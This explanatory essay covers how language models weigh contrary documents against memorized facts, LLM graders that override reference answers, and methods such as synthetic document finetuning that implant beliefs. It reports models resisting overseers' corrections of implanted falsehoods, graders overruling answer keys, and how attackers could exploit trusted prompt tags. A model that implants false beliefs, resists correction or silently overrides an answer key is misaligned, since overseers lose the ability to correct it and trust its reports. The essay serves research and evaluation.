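When a document contradicts a memorized fact, a model can reject a true correction or accept a false one. Making the model more likely to accept any contrary text reduces the first mistake but increases the second.

Let *q* be the share of contrary documents that are right and *a* the share that the model accepts. If it accepts right and wrong documents equally often, and its own answer is right whenever the document is wrong, then

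error rate = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 71.7% of false sentences about famous subjects after giving its own answer. If 90% of contrary documents are right, a model that accepts them at that rate errs in about 33% of conflicts (0.9 × 0.283 + 0.1 × 0.717). If only 20% are right, it errs in about 63%.

| What the model accepts | Errors if 90% of documents are right | Errors if 20% of documents are right |
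|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 20% |
| Half of all documents | 50% | 50% |
| 71.7% of all documents | 33% | 63% |
| Everything | 10% | 80% |
| 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones | 5.5% | 9% |

No fixed rate of accepting contrary documents avoids both mistakes. The best rate is 100% when most of the documents are right, though the model then accepts every false claim, and 0% when most are wrong, though it then rejects every true one. The model in the last row does well in both settings because it accepts true claims far more often than false ones.

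The first four rows assume that a model accepts true and false claims equally often. Jeripity Venkata didn't test this, because all the sentences in that experiment were false. Some were also absurd, so a model might accept real corrections more often.

One mistake may also do more harm than the other. If accepting a falsehood does ten times as much harm as refusing a correction, a model that can't tell corrections from falsehoods should refuse everything, even when 90% of the documents are right. Accepting everything would do 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of harm per conflict, compared with 0.9 for refusing everything.

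### Corrections that meet the most resistance

Facts that appear often in a model's training text tend to be harder to override with context. The hardest beliefs to correct this way should therefore be widely repeated errors and facts that were true for a long time before they changed. Equatorial Guinea's capital is an example of the second kind, since decades of text correctly named it as Malabo before it changed.

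Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Judging Against the Reference*, where they gave models answers that contradicted what the models had memorized. The models overrode the given answer more often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. It may therefore be fairly easy to teach a model about a new sports champion in context, but hard to teach it that a country's capital has moved after decades in one place, because text written before the move makes the old capital look permanent.

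Marjanović and colleagues found the opposite, though mostly with facts their models hadn't memorized. Lee and colleagues' result has a similar weakness, since the models may have had no settled answer to some of the questions about fast-changing facts.

A model also needs an estimate of how much time has passed since its training ended. Suppose a country has a one in 1,000 chance of moving its capital in any given year. If the estimate is one year, the odds that the capital is still the same are 999 to 1. Two independent reports of a move, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, reduce the odds to about 2.5 to 1, so the model should keep its old answer. If the estimate is ten years, the odds start at about 99 to 1, and the same two reports make the move about four times as likely as not. Putting the current date in the prompt can therefore make a correction more credible without adding any evidence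 about the capital.

True news can also look less plausible than a false alternative. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) paired real events that happened after a model's training data ended with invented versions. In one real event, an airliner crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. In the invented version, it landed safely. Models that had never read about these events often preferred the invented versions, probably because the researchers had picked surprising news. A model that accepted only plausible corrections would have rejected some important true ones.

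Models sometimes avoid the problem by declining to answer. When Wang and colleagues asked open questions about recent events, untrained models refused about half the time on the grounds that the event came after their training data. Refusing prevents some false answers, but it doesn't help a user who has just supplied the news and wants the model to use it.

### Graders that overrule the answer key

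Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and checks whether the candidate matches the reference. It can do this without treating the reference as true, so the facts it has memorized should not affect the grade.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 models as graders. For each question in four sets, they replaced the reference answer with a wrong one and wrote two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The grader should accept the candidate that matches the reference it was given. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions.

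| Grader | Original reference | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Half of the candidates match the reference, so a grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to that, at 49.8%, and Lee and colleagues found that the most common failure was rejecting a candidate that matched the reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so even if it rejected every matching candidate, it must also have accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the reference.

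The models' own knowledge seems to be the cause. When a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, replacing the reference with that answer left the grader's accuracy about the same. Graders also did worse when the replacement was a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern with famous and obscure capitals. Models may therefore resist a true correction more if the new answer is already famous for something else.

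Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. With random replacements on SciQ, firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced its accuracy loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although this helped with plausible replacements. Reasoning can give a model more opportunity to recall that the reference is wrong.

Lee and colleagues' results for newer models suggest that this is not a fundamental limitation of using models as graders, although they call it one. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set of questions, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the version without reasoning. Some training evidently teaches a model to separate grading from the question of what is true.

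Following the answer key strictly can also produce wrong grades, because real keys contain errors and go out of date. A grader could instead mark each answer against the reference and separately report any reference that seems wrong. A person could then use these reports to correct the key, without the grader silently changing the scores.

### Remedies that change the prompt or the model's trust in it

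Developers and operators can try to get a correction accepted in several ways, which change different things.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and source details in the prompt | The strength of the evidence for one claim | One conversation |
| An instruction on which source to trust | How the model understands its task | One conversation |
| Post-training on partly unreliable text | How readily the model accepts text in general | Every conversation |
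| Editing weights | One stored association | Every conversation |
| Training on synthetic documents | A fact and some of what follows from it | Every conversation |

Adding supporting evidence to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it works for falsehoods as well as truths. The instruction-tuned models that Pandere and colleagues tested usually resisted a bare false sentence but accepted most false claims that came in a coherent passage. A longer, more detailed passage therefore makes the model accept more claims, closer to "Everything" in the table of errors, without helping it tell true ones from false ones.

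Source information could help the model do that, but only if it is hard to forge. Anyone can write "according to the government's website" in a document, as ChatGPT did in its false passage about Néma. A label that the retrieval program adds after fetching the page itself is harder to forge, provided the model can distinguish the program's labels from text inside the document.

Telling a model to trust the document or to use its own knowledge can have a very large effect, as it did for Claude and GPT-5.5. But the instruction applies to every document in the conversation, so whoever writes it has to know in advance which source will be right. Post-training with a chosen share of errors, which Kim and colleagues proposed, has the same limitation on a larger scale.

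A more selective approach is to train a model to believe one particular part of its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each fact in a special tag before the document about it. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked questions that depended on them. The model used the new fact as if it were its own knowledge in 9% of answers before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

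These figures exaggerate the training's benefit for correcting a model. An answer counted as a failure if it named the prompt as the source of the fact, even when it used the fact correctly. Without the training, the model almost always named the prompt when it went along with the fact. Naming the prompt is a fault in an experiment meant to create false beliefs, but an operator who supplies a correction might prefer an answer that cites its source. The trained model also invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated, which an operator would not want even if the correction were right.

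The training is meant to make the model trust text inside the tag, but it may also make the model trust text outside it. Sutradhar and Roger used a technique that identifies which words the model's internal activity points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". After the training, these words appeared less often even when false statements were elsewhere in the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation. If this reflects lower scepticism, the model also became easier to mislead through text outside the tag. An attacker who could write inside the tag would have still more influence. Sutradhar and Roger regard the training as a research tool, not as something to use in deployed models.

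### Remedies that change the weights

Correcting a fact in a model's weights means the old fact doesn't have to be overridden by context in every new conversation. One approach, weight editing, looks for where the model stores an association and changes the weights there. AlphaEdit, for example, treats some of the weights as a store of keys and values. It finds the internal pattern for a subject such as France and changes the weights so that the pattern retrieves Rome instead of Paris.

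Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, with persuasive prompts and training on synthetic documents, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. After weight editing, the model often adopted one detail or consequence of a fact but failed to use the fact in practical tasks or defend it when challenged. Making more edits for each fact didn't reliably help.

This comparison may be unfair to AlphaEdit. The false facts were detailed stories, and the researchers had to break them into single sentences that it could handle, such as one giving the margin of a vote on abortion in Kansas. Changing a country's capital is closer to the kind of edit AlphaEdit is meant for, so it might do better there. But even a successful edit to "Malabo" may leave the model believing that the capital is on an island, since that belief may be stored elsewhere. And as Hase and colleagues argue,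 it is often unclear what else should change after an edit.

Training on synthetic documents changes more at once. In a method that Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described in April 2025, researchers first write a detailed description of a world in which the chosen fact is true. A language model then writes and revises many kinds of documents from that world, such as news reports and textbook pages. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. They used 40,000 documents for most of their tests.

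How well this works depends on how plausible the fact is. Wang and colleagues compared invented recent events with "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. Models adopted most of the false facts when answering ordinary questions. In the hardest test, which described both versions and asked which was true, belief fell steadily as the facts became less plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when shown both laws.

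Slocum and colleagues studied this in more detail with four classes of fact. The most plausible were events after the end of the training data (such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group) and false versions of earlier events. Technical falsehoods (such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air) were less plausible, and egregious falsehoods were the least plausible. They used a multiple-choice question to measure the probability that the model gave to the false answer before this training. On most tests, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts in how well the training succeeded. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

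The lower the probability a model assigns to a claim before training, the harder it is to train the model to believe it. This is some of the best evidence that entrenchment matters outside the prompt. A model that assigns a false answer low probability is usually confident in the true one, so the result also shows that confidence predicts resistance, though to training rather than to contrary context.

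Less plausible falsehoods also left traces inside the model. The researchers trained 20 false facts and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B, then looked for a pattern of internal activity that separated true statements from false ones. The pattern they found identified the technical and egregious falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the training data and three of the five dated before it. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that were identified, since the synthetic documents might have left other traces. But the falsehoods that were missed looked the same as real knowledge, so neither the model nor its developers would have an easy way to find such mistakes.

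Training on paraphrases of one description was enough to make the model give the new answer to direct questions, but training on many kinds of documents made it much better at applying the fact to related problems. Whether the documents mentioned famous people and institutions, invented ones or none made little difference. A model trained this way may therefore learn an error from documents with no recognizable source about as readily as from documents that cite a respected one.

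Almost all these experiments replaced a true belief with a false one, whereas a correction does the reverse. A correction should often be easier, because a true fact fits better with the rest of what the model knows. Wang and colleagues did test teaching models about real events that happened after their training data ended, and found that synthetic documents worked as well as real ones, and sometimes better. Updating an outdated fact lies somewhere in between, because the new fact is true but much of the model's older knowledge fits the old one.

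The cost is moderate for a single important fact but high for thousands. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text for each fact, which cost $80 to generate with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. Models came to believe plausible facts after training on far less text, between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but egregious facts required more varied documents. Belief in one egregious fact was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% when 2,000 documents were repeated instead.

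Training can also damage other abilities. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes using the method at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Between 2% and 10% of the outputs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trailed off into gibberish, while Kimi K2.5 had almost no such problem. Some trained models also scored lower on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

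Højmark and Scheurer often found that a model could state the new fact when asked but ignored it during a task. They made the model use the fact more by leaving out ordinary web text and a marker at the start of each document. Slocum and colleagues had added both to stop the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations. A developer correcting a model's belief about a capital has to find a setting between these two failures. The damage to general abilities may be avoidable, since another team replied to the post that its model kept its abilities when the document training came before instruction tuning.

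### Firm beliefs as protection and as an obstacle

There is a good case for making models hold well-established facts firmly. Most claims that Warsaw isn't the capital of Poland are mistakes, fiction or attempts to mislead, so a model that reads the open web should rarely accept one. Sokol and colleagues talked every model they tested out of basic facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 without offering any evidence. A model that abandons facts this easily can't reliably check a document, resist a prompt injection or tell a user they are wrong.

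One argument against firm beliefs is that a model has no internal way to distinguish the mistaken ones from the true ones. A belief that came from an outdated page or a training error can be as firm as a true one. Slocum and colleagues told models trained on false facts that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. This only slightly reduced the models' belief in those facts. In debates with a second model, the trained models often argued back and cited details from the invented world. If a developer accidentally trained such an error into a model, an overseer might be unable to correct it with a prompt.

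More thinking time may not help either. Qwen3-32B kept its implanted beliefs after up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning in which it was supposed to look for contradictions. In one case it noted that the common advice for baking cakes was 350°F but still chose 450°F.

These two views conflict only if a model has to treat all contrary text alike. Suppose its prior odds favor Malabo over Ciudad de la Paz by 1,000 to 1. An anonymous sentence with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of Ciudad de la Paz lowers those odds to 200 to 1, so the model keeps its belief. An official notice through a channel the model has good reason to trust might have a likelihood ratio of 50,000, which would make Ciudad de la Paz 50 times as probable as Malabo, even though the initial belief was just as firm. The aim should therefore be to make models better at judging sources, not to make all their beliefs firmer or weaker.

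Overseers often need a model only to act on a correction, whether or not it is convinced. This partly answers the objection that overseers should be able to correct a model even when it finds their evidence weak. A grader can follow an answer key it thinks is wrong, and an assistant can use a company's new price list while noting that it contradicts an older one. If a model had to believe every correction, it would lose its protection against falsehoods whenever an overseer made a mistake or an attacker impersonated one.

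Wang and colleagues warn that if models come to expect people to alter their beliefs routinely, they may trust human statements less, which would make honest corrections harder. They advise caution about using the method outside research, and recommend that developers who do use it in a widely deployed model tell the model and announce it publicly.

### Checking a correction

A model's giving the new answer to one question is very little evidence that its belief has changed. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and that the core problem in changing these tendencies is measuring them. The theory of belief change suggests what to measure, and the table applies it to a model that has learned of Equatorial Guinea's new capital.

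| Check | Example | Answer it should give |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ciudad de la Paz is the capital of which country? | Equatorial Guinea |
| Consequence | Is Equatorial Guinea's capital on an island? | No |
| History | What was its capital in 2020? | Malabo |
| Unrelated fact | What is the capital of Gabon? | Libreville |
| Long context | The original question, after many pages that include an old article naming Malabo | Ciudad de la Paz |
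| Contrary pressure | A user insists, without evidence, that the capital is still Malabo | Ciudad de la Paz |
| Later correction | A reliable notice reports that the capital has moved back | Malabo |

Rewording the question tests extensionality. The reversed question in the table is useful because a model could learn to complete "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is" correctly and still fail to name the country when given the capital. The checks should also include the wording that most strongly favored the old answer before the correction.

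Questions about consequences test whether the model has also changed its related beliefs. The best ones don't mention the changed fact. In one false fact, Sutradhar and Roger made New York City the capital of Canada and placed it in the Himalayas. They asked how many meters above sea level Canada's capital sits and requested an itinerary suited to its climate. A model that only repeats the new fact can fail such questions. The question about 2020 tests for the opposite failure, in which the model replaces one name with the other everywhere, even in statements about the past.

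Correcting one fact should leave unrelated facts unchanged. Training can do more general damage than a check of a few neighboring capitals would reveal. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts made true and false statements harder to separate inside a model. Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities for 24 real things with those for 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or the invented "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the two groups apart. Their scores on three standard tests barely changed, so those scores alone would not have revealed the damage.

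Long contexts matter most for corrections made in the prompt, since other text can distract the model from them or contradict them, but corrections made in the weights should be tested in long contexts too. Wang and colleagues hadn't thoroughly tested how a model with an implanted belief responds to repeated contrary information, which it might encounter while working for hours with outside documents. They thought it might gradually return to its old belief, which would be good if the implanted belief were false but not if it were a true correction.

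To test whether models kept their new beliefs when challenged, Sutradhar and Roger asked each model about its new fact, then asked it to reconsider, and then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. They counted a belief as kept only if the model asserted it all three times. Models that learned to believe the tag abandoned the new fact more often than models trained on documents about the fact itself.

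A higher survival rate doesn't automatically make a correction better. The user in that test claimed to have checked authoritative references, and a reasonable model might take such a claim seriously. Pressure without evidence and a well-supported new correction therefore need separate tests, because a model that resists both has only replaced one fixed belief with another.

Developers should also give the model false corrections of the same form, such as a notice that Gabon has moved its capital to Port-Gentil, and vary the sources of both true and false corrections. They can then measure separate acceptance rates for true and false claims, instead of assuming the rates are equal as the calculation at the start did. The tests need to be fairly large. If a model accepts none of 300 independent false corrections, its underlying rate of accepting them is probably below 1%, but if it accepts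 none of 20, the rate could still be almost 14%.
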